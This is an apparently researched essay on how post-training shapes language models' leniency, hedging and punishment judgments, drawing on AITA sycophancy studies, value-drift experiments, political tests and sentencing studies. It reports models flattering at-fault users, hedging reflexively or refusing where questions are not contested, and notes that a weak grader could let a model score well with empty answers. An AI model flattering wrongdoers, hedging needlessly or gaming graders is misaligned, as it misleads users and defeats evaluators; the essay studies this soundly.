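Validation and indirectness both rise by at least 41 points between the base model and SFT in every family. The base figures are shaky, though, because the tuned checkpoints received the posts in their normal chat format while the base models received them as plain text in a question-and-answer layout, and many of the base replies were repetitive or changed subject. Only 32% of SmolLM3's base replies, 45% of Tülu's and 15% of OLMo's passed the coherence check.

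The discarded replies seem very unlikely to account for the jump in SmolLM3's case. The base model's coherent replies comforted the author 14% of the time. To bring the base model up to the SFT checkpoint's 62%, the discarded replies, had they been coherent, would have needed to do so about 84% of the time. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the change, but not its exact size.

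SmolLM3 also had a stage of training on reasoning text between the base model and SFT, so its jump covers both stages. The checkpoint from that stage comforted authors in only 4.7% of coherent replies, which suggests that SFT caused the jump. But it tended to give its reasoning instead of advice, and Yang and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the others.

The effect of preference fine-tuning varied by model. Validation fell by about 10 points in SmolLM3 and 8 in Tülu, but rose by 14 in OLMo. Indirectness fell by 4 points in SmolLM3, but rose by 13 in Tülu and 18 in OLMo. Yang and colleagues' headline result excludes these increases in indirectness because it uses an average ELEPHANT score that leaves out indirectness on AITA posts. Preference training therefore seems to affect responses to people who have done something wrong more than the headline result suggests, though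 still less than SFT does.

Base models already accepted the author's framing about nine times in ten, so tuning can't have created that tendency. In OLMo, preference fine-tuning lowered the rate by 17 points, to near the human level, while also making the model more comforting.

None of the three features is a judgment about whether the act was wrong. Suppose Dana, the embezzling bookkeeper, posts her story, and a model replies that carrying her mother's debts alone must have been exhausting and that she should perhaps think about talking to the trustees. The reply is comforting and indirect, but it doesn't say whether the theft was wrong. It could add that the theft was wrong and still be just as indirect. The free-text scores show that tuned models treat wrongdoers more gently, but this could easily happen without any change in whom they blame.

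### One-word verdicts

Yang and colleagues also asked every checkpoint to answer the same posts with only "YTA" or "NTA". These figures are the share of at-fault authors each checkpoint cleared:

| | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 99.7% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 80.0% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The base models gave nearly the same label whatever the post said. SmolLM3's base model answered "YTA" almost every time and OLMo's answered "NTA" almost every time, which shows a preference for one string of letters over another. Comparing such a model with its tuned version therefore doesn't measure leniency, even though the labels became far more lenient after tuning in SmolLM3, somewhat more lenient in Tülu and a little harsher in OLMo.

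A model that clears 99.4% of the people whom readers blamed could be extremely forgiving, or it could give the same answer whatever the post says. Yang and colleagues make this point about the base models, and I think it also applies to the finished Tülu. Testing it with a different pair of labels, or with the meanings of the same labels swapped, would help separate the two explanations. If Tülu still cleared nearly everyone, the leniency would be real. Testing it on posts where readers cleared the writer wouldn't help, because "NTA" is the right answer to those.

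The comparison between the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints is more useful, at least for SmolLM3 and OLMo, because their answers vary from post to post. Preference fine-tuning made SmolLM3 far less lenient. Its leniency fell from 92% to 66% even after excluding answers with no usable verdict, which made up 11% of answers after SFT and 17% after preference fine-tuning. In OLMo, the share of authors cleared rose by 2 points, which is barely outside the margin of error. On these verdicts, preference fine-tuning did not consistently make models more likely to excuse people.

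### The case for blaming preference training

Many researchers have nonetheless assumed that models are sycophantic because of preference training. They argue that people like answers that take their side, so training on people's choices must favour such answers. Decent evidence supports the premise. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, Cheng and colleagues had people read replies from, or chat with, an AI that either endorsed the user's conduct or didn't. Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% higher in quality. The margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found in preference data mostly show the same preference.

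The ELEPHANT paper has the most direct evidence about advice. Cheng and colleagues compared the answers people had preferred and rejected for 1,404 personal advice requests from three preference datasets. The preferred answers were more often validating and more often indirect. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it. The comparison didn't cover whether an answer cleared the person asking of wrongdoing, which is the feature closest to leniency.

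If those preferences carried over, preference fine-tuning should increase validation and indirectness and leave framing unchanged. On the AITA posts, validation rose in one of the three model families and indirectness in two. Framing hardly changed in SmolLM3 and Tülu but fell sharply in OLMo. The prediction did poorly, but these results don't decisively refute it, because the three families were trained on different preference data from the data the ELEPHANT paper examined.

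Yang and colleagues therefore examined the training data. They recorded each model's internal activity when an answer agreed with the user's opinion and when it disagreed, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Then they measured how strongly samples of training text activated this direction. SFT data and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu, and preference data scored higher in OLMo. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. SFT also involved 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference tuning, so they conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

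I don't find the exposure argument very convincing. Average scores make sense for SFT, where the model imitates the answers, but DPO trains on pairs, so the relevant measure is how far the preferred answer differs from the rejected one. Yang and colleagues also measured this difference, and the preferred answers scored higher in all three families. By this measure, the preference data did push toward sycophancy, even in SmolLM3 and Tülu, where validation of at-fault authors then fell.

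The measure has problems. Adding the sycophancy direction to a model's activity should make its answers more sycophantic. On 20 test prompts, this raised SmolLM3's average score from 23 to 50 out of 100 and Tülu's from 22 to 42, but OLMo's only from 27 to 28. Adding the direction strongly also made the models answer "Agree" when the flattering answer was to disagree, so it may partly capture a habit of saying yes.

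The stage-by-stage scores are better evidence, and they show that sycophancy was mostly in place before preference fine-tuning began. They can't show how it got into the SFT data. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger commercial models wrote much of that data, and those models had already been through preference training. SmolLM3 may have learned to comfort people by imitating models that learned it from human raters. In that case, human preferences would be the original cause.

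Preference training can move a model's verdicts toward blame if the other people in a conflict get a say in which answers are better. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. For each conflict, the model lists the other people affected and generates several replies. A frozen copy of the model then plays each of those people, as well as the user, and accepts or vetoes each reply. A variant of DPO trains the model to prefer replies that everyone accepts over replies that someone vetoes. This training reduced the rate at which the model cleared at-fault AITA posters from 75.0% to 34.1%.

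### Leniency or loyalty to the narrator?

In an AITA post, the narrator is also the accused. When a model clears the narrator, the reason may be that it rarely blames anyone or that it favors whoever tells the story. The difference matters for punishment because judges and jurors hear about offenders from other people.

Researchers have tried to detect loyalty by telling one conflict from both sides. They start with a post whose author readers had cleared and rewrite it from the other party's perspective. A model sees the two versions separately and gives a one-word verdict on each narrator. Yang and colleagues ran this test on 1,591 pairs. The figures are the share of pairs in which a checkpoint cleared both narrators:

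| | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The base models' figures again reflect a fixed label. The tuned checkpoints very often clear both sides, and within each family, preference fine-tuning shifts this rate in the same direction as it did for at-fault authors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method reduced this rate too, from 62.9% to 26.6%. Because a model that blamed everyone would do well on both of their measures, they also track how often a model blames both narrators.

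*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this result as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because favoring both opposing users requires inconsistent moral judgments. That is true if "not the asshole" (NTA) means that the other person is to blame, as it usually does on Reddit, where readers have a separate label for cases in which nobody is. But the models had only two labels, so a model that considered nobody at fault would have to answer "NTA" to both narrators, and its judgments would be consistent. The two-sided test can rule out that a model blames exactly one party per conflict, but it can't distinguish a model that sides with whoever is narrating from one that is lenient toward both parties.

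Asking about the other person would distinguish loyalty to the narrator from general leniency. If Dana tells the story, a loyal model should clear her and blame the charity's director for calling the police, while a lenient model would clear them both. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) came close to this test in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, where four tuned models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict. Across 2,939 recent AITA posts, the models blamed the other party alone in 55.6% of their verdicts, so they had no general reluctance to blame people. This doesn't prove loyalty, because AITA readers also side with most posters, and the other party often did behave badly.

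Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then changed how each story was told while keeping the conflict the same. Removing a sentence or altering a trivial detail changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the models vary when asked the same thing twice. Point-of-view rewrites changed 24.3%, but that figure combines two kinds of rewrite. One put the story in the third person, with the poster as "the main person", and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person and only removed the forum's jargon and conventions, and still changed 21.3%. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from the story no longer looking like a Reddit post, rather than from the change in who is speaking.

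The direction of the changes doesn't fit loyalty well, either. When the narrator's voice was removed, verdicts against the narrator alone and against the other party alone both became less common, and the models more often blamed everyone or no one. If the models had been siding with the narrator, blame should have shifted from the other party to the narrator.

Another set of rewrites added a short remark to the story. When the narrator said that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 points. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also raised them, by 1.9 points, whereas a model that simply agreed with the narrator would have become more lenient. In one story, a man questions his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him when he said he had done nothing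 wrong.

How the researcher asked for the verdict had a larger effect than any of this. In a sample chosen to include many posts with at-fault narrators, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to pick a verdict and then explain it, but in only 9.2% when they received the story without instructions. Many of these free replies offered support and practical advice, and about a fifth reached no verdict. Two human annotators who sorted such replies into categories agreed on only 66% of a test set, but they agreed on 89% when they only had to say whether a reply implicated the narrator.

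The models judge more strictly in a forced choice than when someone asks them for advice in an ordinary chat, so two studies using different formats could report very different levels of leniency for the same model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested only finished models, and it is unclear whether the gap between the two formats comes from post-training or already existed in the base models.

Yang and colleagues' stage-by-stage results also concern only people telling their own story, so they can't separate leniency from loyalty to the person telling it. Borah and colleagues compared how base and tuned models judge third parties, but only for breaches of local custom, and the direction of the change varied between models. A better test would give each checkpoint Dana's case three times, as her own account, as the director's and as a newspaper report, and ask each time how much she was to blame.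 Leniency from post-training would soften the verdict in all three versions, while loyalty would soften it only in Dana's own account.

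## Does post-training make models hedge about punishment and desert?

When asked how much someone is to blame, a model can describe two views and choose neither. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. People who know all the arguments still disagree about the death penalty, so a model that sets out both sides is describing a real disagreement. But almost everyone agrees that a man who punches a stranger unprovoked has done wrong. If a model answers that perspectives differ, it misreports what people think and gives the person asking nothing useful.

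The first answer shows warranted balance and the second reflexive hedging. The wording can be identical in both, so researchers need to compare a model's answers to contested questions with its answers to clear ones. Here are invented hedging rates for a base model and two tuned versions of it:

| | Hedges on the death penalty | Hedges on the attacker's guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 5% |
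| Tuned: more balanced | 80% | 5% |
| Tuned: hedges by reflex | 80% | 60% |

A study that used only death penalty questions couldn't distinguish the two tuned versions. Most of the research has this problem because it uses contested political topics. It can show that post-training makes models hedge more, but it rarely shows whether they hedge where they shouldn't.

Many questions about punishment have a clear part and a contested part. Dana plainly did wrong, but reasonable people could recommend anything from repayment to a few years in prison. A good answer might be firm about her guilt and tentative about her sentence, and a study that gave the whole answer one label would miss that difference.

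### Neutral answers at each stage of training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the post-training themselves, so they knew what data each model had been post-trained on. They started with four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. For SFT they used two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by another OpenAI model, mostly for practical tasks.

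They then trained the SFT models on preference data from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model, and it largely stops updating the model once the preferred answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

To track the models' opinions, the team took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. At checkpoints throughout training, each model answered every question five times in free text. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, where "neutral" included avoiding the question. When two researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

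On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama. This probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point, but raised support for immigration by 15. WildChat also led to more neutral answers than Alpaca on the other topics.

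Most of this difference comes from the datasets. GPT-4o rated 72.3% of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions as neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples took the supportive side. The same base model therefore learned to hedge from WildChat and to agree from Alpaca, although nobody designed either dataset to teach opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues also sorted a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that imitates these conversations therefore learns mainly to decline rather than to weigh arguments. The trained models' own neutral answers may divide differently from the training data.

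Preference fine-tuning moved the models less, and it mostly reduced their neutrality. Bhatia and colleagues report results for training on UltraFeedback with each of the three methods, covering abortion, immigration and climate change. Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations of topic and method, by 5 to 24 points. They call these changes minimal, which is fair for the smallest but understates the largest. Preference fine-tuning clearly didn't teach these models to hedge. The AITA results by training stage fit this, since most of the increase in indirect advice also came with SFT.

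As with SmolLM3's comforting replies, human preferences may still be the original source, because GPT-3.5 had been through preference training before it wrote the answers in WildChat.

### Why preference data changed so little

Bhatia and colleagues say this happens because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance. They differ in length, tone or style, so choosing between them teaches a model little about which side to take. In the RLHF formula, if a hedged answer and a committed one are equally likely to be preferred, their rewards are equal and training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

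To test the explanation, the team built preference data in which the stances did differ. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger tuned model, wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always preferred in half of the runs, and the opposing answer in the other half.

Of the 11 topics, only the death penalty is about punishment. The paper's appendix reports how the constructed data changed answers on this topic, but gives no separate death-penalty figures for SFT or UltraFeedback. The table shows the changes from the SFT model in percentage points.

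| SFT data and model | Method | Trained to oppose: neutral | Trained to oppose: opposition | Trained to support: neutral | Trained to support: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Llama 3B | PPO | −13 | +14 | +3 | 0 |
| WildChat, Llama 3B | DPO | −79 | +81 | −23 | +30 |
| WildChat, Llama 3B | SimPO | +2 | −1 | +8 | −1 |
| WildChat, Qwen 4B | PPO | −6 | +5 | +4 | 0 |
| WildChat, Qwen 4B | DPO | −50 | +50 | −9 | +16 |
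| WildChat, Qwen 4B | SimPO | −2 | +2 | +7 | 0 |
| Alpaca, Llama or Qwen | PPO | −15 | +23 | +1 | +1 |
| Alpaca, Llama or Qwen | DPO | −39 | +49 | +25 | +11 |
| Alpaca, Llama or Qwen | SimPO | +3 | 0 | +13 | +2 |

The Alpaca rows list two models because the paper prints identical changes for both. One set must be a copy of the other, but it's unclear which model the figures belong to.

Llama's neutral answers on the death penalty fell by 79 points under DPO, so at least 79% of its answers must have been neutral after SFT on WildChat. By the same reasoning, at least 39% of the Alpaca model's answers after SFT were neutral, at least 36% opposed the death penalty and at least 11% favoured it, so at most 53% were neutral. If the Alpaca figures are also for Llama, SFT on WildChat left the model neutral at least 26 points more often than SFT on Alpaca did. We can't say how far either dataset moved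 the model without figures for the base model.

DPO could remove nearly all of this hedging when the preferred answers opposed the death penalty. It was much less effective at producing support. Training the Alpaca model toward support cut opposition by 36 points, but 25 of those points went to neutral answers and only 11 to support. Neutral answers became more common in seven of the nine runs in the table that rewarded support, although several of the increases are small enough to be chance. So training a model away from a view can make it hedge more, even when the preferred answers were supposed to take a side.

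PPO and SimPO had much less effect than DPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and they found larger shifts when they reduced it. But DPO also uses a reference model, and its β was 0.1, against 0.05 for PPO. In theory, the lower β should have allowed PPO to shift the model more. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 20 times higher than that of the other two. Some of the difference in effect may therefore come from the learning rates rather than the methods themselves.

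One of the prompts the team used to build its death-penalty data asks how we should handle violent criminals. A model that recommended life imprisonment and never mentioned execution could count as neutral on the death penalty, even though its answer is severe and unambiguous. If the test questions include similar ones, some of the "neutral" answers aren't hedges about punishment.

Support for the death penalty does not show that a model is retributivist either. The sample answer in favour calls execution "just", but its stated reasons are that execution stops offenders from reoffending and deters others. Since the death penalty is contested, even a model that answers neutrally four times in five may be appropriately balanced. None of the other ten topics concerns what an individual offender deserves.

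### Penal questions in political tests

Political questionnaires cover punishment more directly. The Political Compass, an online test that researchers often give to language models, includes several statements about punishment to agree or disagree with. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reproduces three of them: that courts should be able to impose the death penalty for the gravest crimes, that punishing offenders matters more than rehabilitating them, and that some criminals aren't worth the effort of rehabilitation.

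Another item, the saying "an eye for an eye", comes closest to retributivism because it makes the wrong itself the measure of the penalty. The other three don't separate desert from other motives. For example, someone might put punishment ahead of rehabilitation purely to deter crime. OpinionQA, an older dataset built from surveys of Americans, also has questions about crime.

There seems to be no published comparison of base and tuned models that reports these items one by one. The main results are overall political scores. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), base models scored close to the centre and their instruction-tuned versions well to the left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found much the same with questions from a large American election survey. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 scored near the political centre, while their tuned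 versions scored close to strong Democrats.

A left-leaning score on the Political Compass is weak evidence that tuning made these models lenient about crime, even though people on the left tend to favour rehabilitation. Only four of the test's 62 items are about punishment, so a model's answers to those four could change or stay the same without much effect on its total.

Opinions about crime also don't follow a model's other opinions very closely. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) scored three small models topic by topic, with negative numbers for left-leaning answers:

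| | Crime | Race | Economy | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.23 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.10 | −0.21 | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.18 | −0.67 | −0.64 | −0.47 |

All three models were closer to the centre on crime than on any other topic shown, and one leaned slightly right. An overall score can therefore be a poor predictor of a model's answers on crime, though these figures don't compare base and tuned versions.

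A model may score near the centre because its views are balanced, because they are contradictory, or because it favours answers in a particular place in the list. The base models in the election-survey study did so by giving a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. They were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, and tuning made them about as consistent as strong partisans. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shuffled the answer options on the Political Compass, so a model that always picked the option in the same place would score near the centre.

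### Forced choice and free text

The format of the answer makes a large difference to whether tuned models appear evasive or opinionated. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models' stances with politicians' social media posts, models could give neutral answers, and tuned models used them more:

| | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.1% | 22.1% |
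| Llama | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen | 5.1% | 16.2% |

The paper also uses an agreement score to measure how consistent a model's stances are. Gemma's score fell from 60.8% to 49.5% with tuning, but with neutral and "not sure" answers excluded, it was 67.8% before and 68.2% after. Tuning had made Gemma hedge more without making its remaining answers less consistent. Among Qwen's answers that took a side, agreement rose from 63.0% to 70.3%.

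But tuning appears to make models more decisive when they have no neutral option. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) had base and tuned models answer 1,222 political questions with yes or no, after showing them examples of people's survey answers. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, so most of its answers were close to 50-50. The tuned version's average was 50%, but its standard deviation was 41 points. The maximum is about 50, which would mean complete certainty on every question. The smaller Llama's standard deviation also rose, from 23 to 38.

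These results are compatible, since tuned models may be more likely to take a neutral answer when one is available and also more certain when they have to choose. But the two studies used different questions, and the survey examples in the yes-or-no test may have led the models to predict a respondent's answer instead of giving their own.

Like the base models that gave nearly the same label to every AITA post, OLMo's base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. Its tuned version answered "no" to all but 66. The same "no" would have made OLMo look merciful if the question had been whether Dana deserves prison, and harsh if it had been whether she deserves a second chance.

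For punishment, the most informative test would give every checkpoint the same case, both in conversation and as a forced choice, and vary the order and wording of the options. Suppose a tuned model answers "it depends" in conversation when asked if the man at the bus stop did wrong, but "yes" in every version of the forced choice. Its hedging would then be reflexive, because the question isn't contested and the model has a stable answer that it doesn't give in conversation. If its forced answers changed with the order of the options, the hedge might describe the model's judgment more accurately than any one of those answers.

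The closest evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who found that language models reached no verdict in about a fifth of their free-form replies to posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum. Those conflicts were often less clear than an unprovoked attack, so we can't tell how much of this hedging was reflexive.

### What developers ask for

Some of the hedging is deliberate. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks its Claude models to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to represent several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. Since early 2024, the company has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits, one of which is to discuss different perspectives on controversial topics "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". The examples given are abortion, gun control, political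 parties, immigration and social justice. Punishment isn't listed, though the death penalty would presumably count as a controversial topic. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* (2026) says that the company still trains for balance in this way and repeats the instructions in the system prompt for Claude on its website.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on the February 2025 revision, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, provided the model didn't promote an agenda. An article reposted by Techyes reported that, under the rules, models should also keep clear moral stances on some issues. The summary of the latest revision, from August 2026, in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions teenagers, false premises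 and the model's account of its own capabilities, but not punishment or a change to the approach to contested questions.

Neither company's published account of these rules singles out punishment, so a model has to infer from general principles whether a case is contested. Those principles support balance on the death penalty, and perhaps on whether retribution is ever a good reason to punish, but they don't support hedging about whether Dana stole the money or whether stealing it was wrong.

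OpenAI's models also don't always follow its Model Spec. The company put overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much newer model. These figures cover every kind of behaviour in the document, so compliance on contested moral questions could be higher or lower.

The best argument for balance is that a popular chatbot talks to millions of people and could push them all in the same direction, whereas a columnist who supports the death penalty is one voice among many. Anthropic argues that a model which favours one side fails to respect users' independence. A simpler reason for caution in individual cases such as Dana's is that a short account of the theft may leave out her record, the local law and whether she has repaid anything, all of which should affect her sentence.

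However, a balanced answer may fail someone who needs a judgment, particularly a victim wondering whether they are right to be angry. A model also has to decide which questions are contested, and that decision is itself a moral judgment. Many countries abolished the death penalty decades ago, and their citizens might find an even-handed answer about it as odd as one about flogging. Fisher (2025) discusses ways to approximate political neutrality, including diversity across AI systems. Individual models could then take sides, but this helps only if people use more than one model.

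Developers could reduce reflexive hedging without giving up balance, but they would have to measure the two separately, which Anthropic's published test doesn't do. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help with opposing positions on 150 political topics. One measure is how often the answers acknowledge opposing views. The highest rate was 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1, a model Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a grader that scores each answer from 1 to 5, with both 4 and 5 counting toward that rate. A 5 means that hedging has made the answer's position difficult to find. The 46% could therefore include both thoughtful answers and very vague ones, and because every topic is contested, the test has no clear cases for comparison.

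The test's main measure is whether a model gives equally helpful answers to both sides, and empty answers can be hard to detect on this measure. Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which had scored 66% with Anthropic's own grader. If a developer used a grader with this weakness to reward answers during training, a model could raise its score by calling embezzlement a complex issue and saying nothing more about Dana's case.

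## Do tuned models punish as much as people do?

When a model names a penalty, we can compare it with the penalties people choose. Most studies that make this comparison tested only tuned models, so they can't show whether post-training made the models harsher or milder.

### Paying to punish

The closest comparison comes from a game in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), in which people and models watch two players divide 30 points that the pair earned together. The first player proposes a split, ranging from 15 points each to 20 for himself and 10 for the second player, who has to accept it. The observer has 10 points and can cut the first player's earnings to zero by giving up a number of points set for that round, from 0 to 9. The second player gets nothing back, and every round has a new pair of players, so the observer gains nothing by punishing.

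The human sample was 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults, averaging about 24 years old. Each played 60 rounds, one for every combination of six splits and ten prices. The models were GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. GPT-3.5 and V3 are tuned chat models rather than base models, although the paper calls them "foundation models". All four are now old, and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind. For each model, the researchers created 1,017 simulated players by giving it the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant at a time.

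All four models punished more often than people. o3-mini's odds of punishing (rounds with punishment divided by rounds without) were 11.7 times people's, GPT-3.5's were 34.8 times and R1's were 44.9 times. The figures printed for V3 contradict each other, so only the direction of the difference is usable. These ratios compare odds rather than frequencies. If a person punished in half of the rounds, o3-mini's ratio would correspond to punishing in about 92% of them.

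People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models mostly accepted an equal split but switched to punishing at 16 to 14, and did so about as often as at 20 to 10. The price affected them less than it affected people. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more, which looks more like a failure to follow the game than like severity.

Points are of no use to a model, so it isn't surprising that the price of punishing didn't affect its choices. The people had little to lose either, since each point was worth 0.01 yuan.

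A more serious problem is that participants had to rate their feelings before each decision. When Liu and colleagues dropped the ratings in a second experiment, both people and models punished less. The ratings had increased punishment about as much in o3-mini as in people, and more in the other three models. They may fully explain why GPT-3.5 punished more than people did. That gap was 3.55 in log-odds, and the ratings had raised GPT-3.5's log-odds of punishing by 4.46 more than people's. Subtracting this effect suggests that GPT-3.5 would punish less than people without the ratings. After the same adjustment, o3-mini's odds of punishing are still about 11 times people's, and R1's are about 16 times people's. These estimates are rough because only 76 people took part in the version without ratings.

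### The human average without the human spread

People in the game varied their response with the size of the unfairness, while the models responded to any unfairness in the same way. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found a similar lack of gradation in reactions to a remark. In their scenario, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and Person X says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. Earlier research found that people condemn this remark as sexist, even though they use the same statistics about gender and jobs in their own estimates.

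In one test, participants could give Person X some money. People had given less to a Person X who made the remark than to one who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same, giving nothing in the first case and 15 cents in the second. GPT-4o gave almost the same amount in both cases (14 and 15 cents), although it had also rated the remark poorly.

The lack of variation is clearest in the ratings. On a 7-point scale, 348 people gave Person X median scores of 3 to 4 for being fair, just, accurate and intelligent. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four. Claude gave the lowest possible score for "fair" and "just" in all 840 responses, although the researchers used a setting that allows answers to vary. People also condemned similar remarks less when the remarks were about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, but the models condemned a remark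 about butchers as strongly as one about doctors.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it treats 840 answers from one model like answers from 840 people. One person who answered the same question 840 times would probably be repetitive too. The narrow spread matters a great deal if a researcher or lawyer uses the model to stand in for a group, but little if someone wants a single opinion.

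A matching average can also mislead. Suppose half of a human sample would give Dana no prison time and the other half would give her three years, for an average of eighteen months. A model that answered "eighteen months" every time would match that average while recommending a sentence that nobody in the sample chose.

### Sentences and damages

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five tuned models for actual penalties. One case resembles Dana's. An employee of a medical practice steals from patients over a long period, and the prompt describes the thief as either a doctor or a receptionist. In an earlier human study, people gave the offender with the more prestigious job about eight months longer. The models' average sentences, in years, were:

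| | Receptionist | Doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 | 3.21 | +2 months |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 | 3.35 | −1 month |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 | 3.14 | +13 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 | 3.67 | −3 months |
| People (earlier study) | | | +8 months |

On average, the models added about three months for the doctor. Each prompt had at most ten usable answers, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

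The empty cells matter more for the question of severity. The human benchmark gives only the difference between the two sentences, so we can't tell whether three years is more than people would give. The table also leaves out Claude Sonnet 4, which produced no usable sentence in up to 30 attempts at each prompt, and any comparison of penalties will likewise exclude the models most reluctant to name one.

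The other prestige tests also leave open whether the models are harsher or milder than people overall. In a discrimination case, the models awarded employees about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, compared with three times in the human benchmark. In a capital case, they rated a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely on a 10-point scale when an expert witness came from Ohio State instead of Yale, compared with 1.5 points for people. Most of the models were therefore less swayed by prestige than people are.

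The models also differed widely from each other, so there is no single level at which tuned models punish. For the same prestigious employer, Claude's average award was $17.2 million and Gemini's was $74.5 million.

Liu also tested sympathy for victims, but asked about the victim's character rather than the offender's punishment. People rate someone about half a point more moral on a 9-point scale after something bad has happened to her. When a classmate broke a student's iPad, the models raised their rating of the student by 0.5 to 1.9 points. One theory is that people think better of victims because this motivates them to punish offenders. If so, the models might also be harsher toward the classmate, but Liu didn't test this.

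Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, studied sentencing on a much larger scale. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender or whether the court broadcast the trial. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions. The models' sentences varied with details that should have made no difference, and the biases were stronger for demographic details. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to the courts' actual sentences tended to be more biased.

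The judgments include the sentences that real judges imposed, which could serve as a human baseline. But the study measures inconsistency, bias and uneven accuracy, none of which shows whether a model is harsher than judges overall. In a hypothetical example from the paper, judges sentence both men and women to 150 months, while a model gives men 100 months and women 200. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the model's average matches the judges' even though each of its sentences is off by 50 months.

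### Anger and the defendant's own words

A model's severity also depends on what else is in the prompt. Angry people tend to blame others more and recommend harsher punishment, even when their anger has nothing to do with the case. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether the same is true of several open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They induced anger either by describing an angry state in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with anger to the model's internal activity.

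The model then read short cases, such as one about a used-car salesman who hid a defect that later cost the buyer $1,000. It rated its agreement on a 5-point scale with two statements, that the person should be blamed and that the punishment should be severe. When the researchers induced anger by altering the model's internal activity and let it reason before answering, both ratings tended to rise. Without reasoning, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models.

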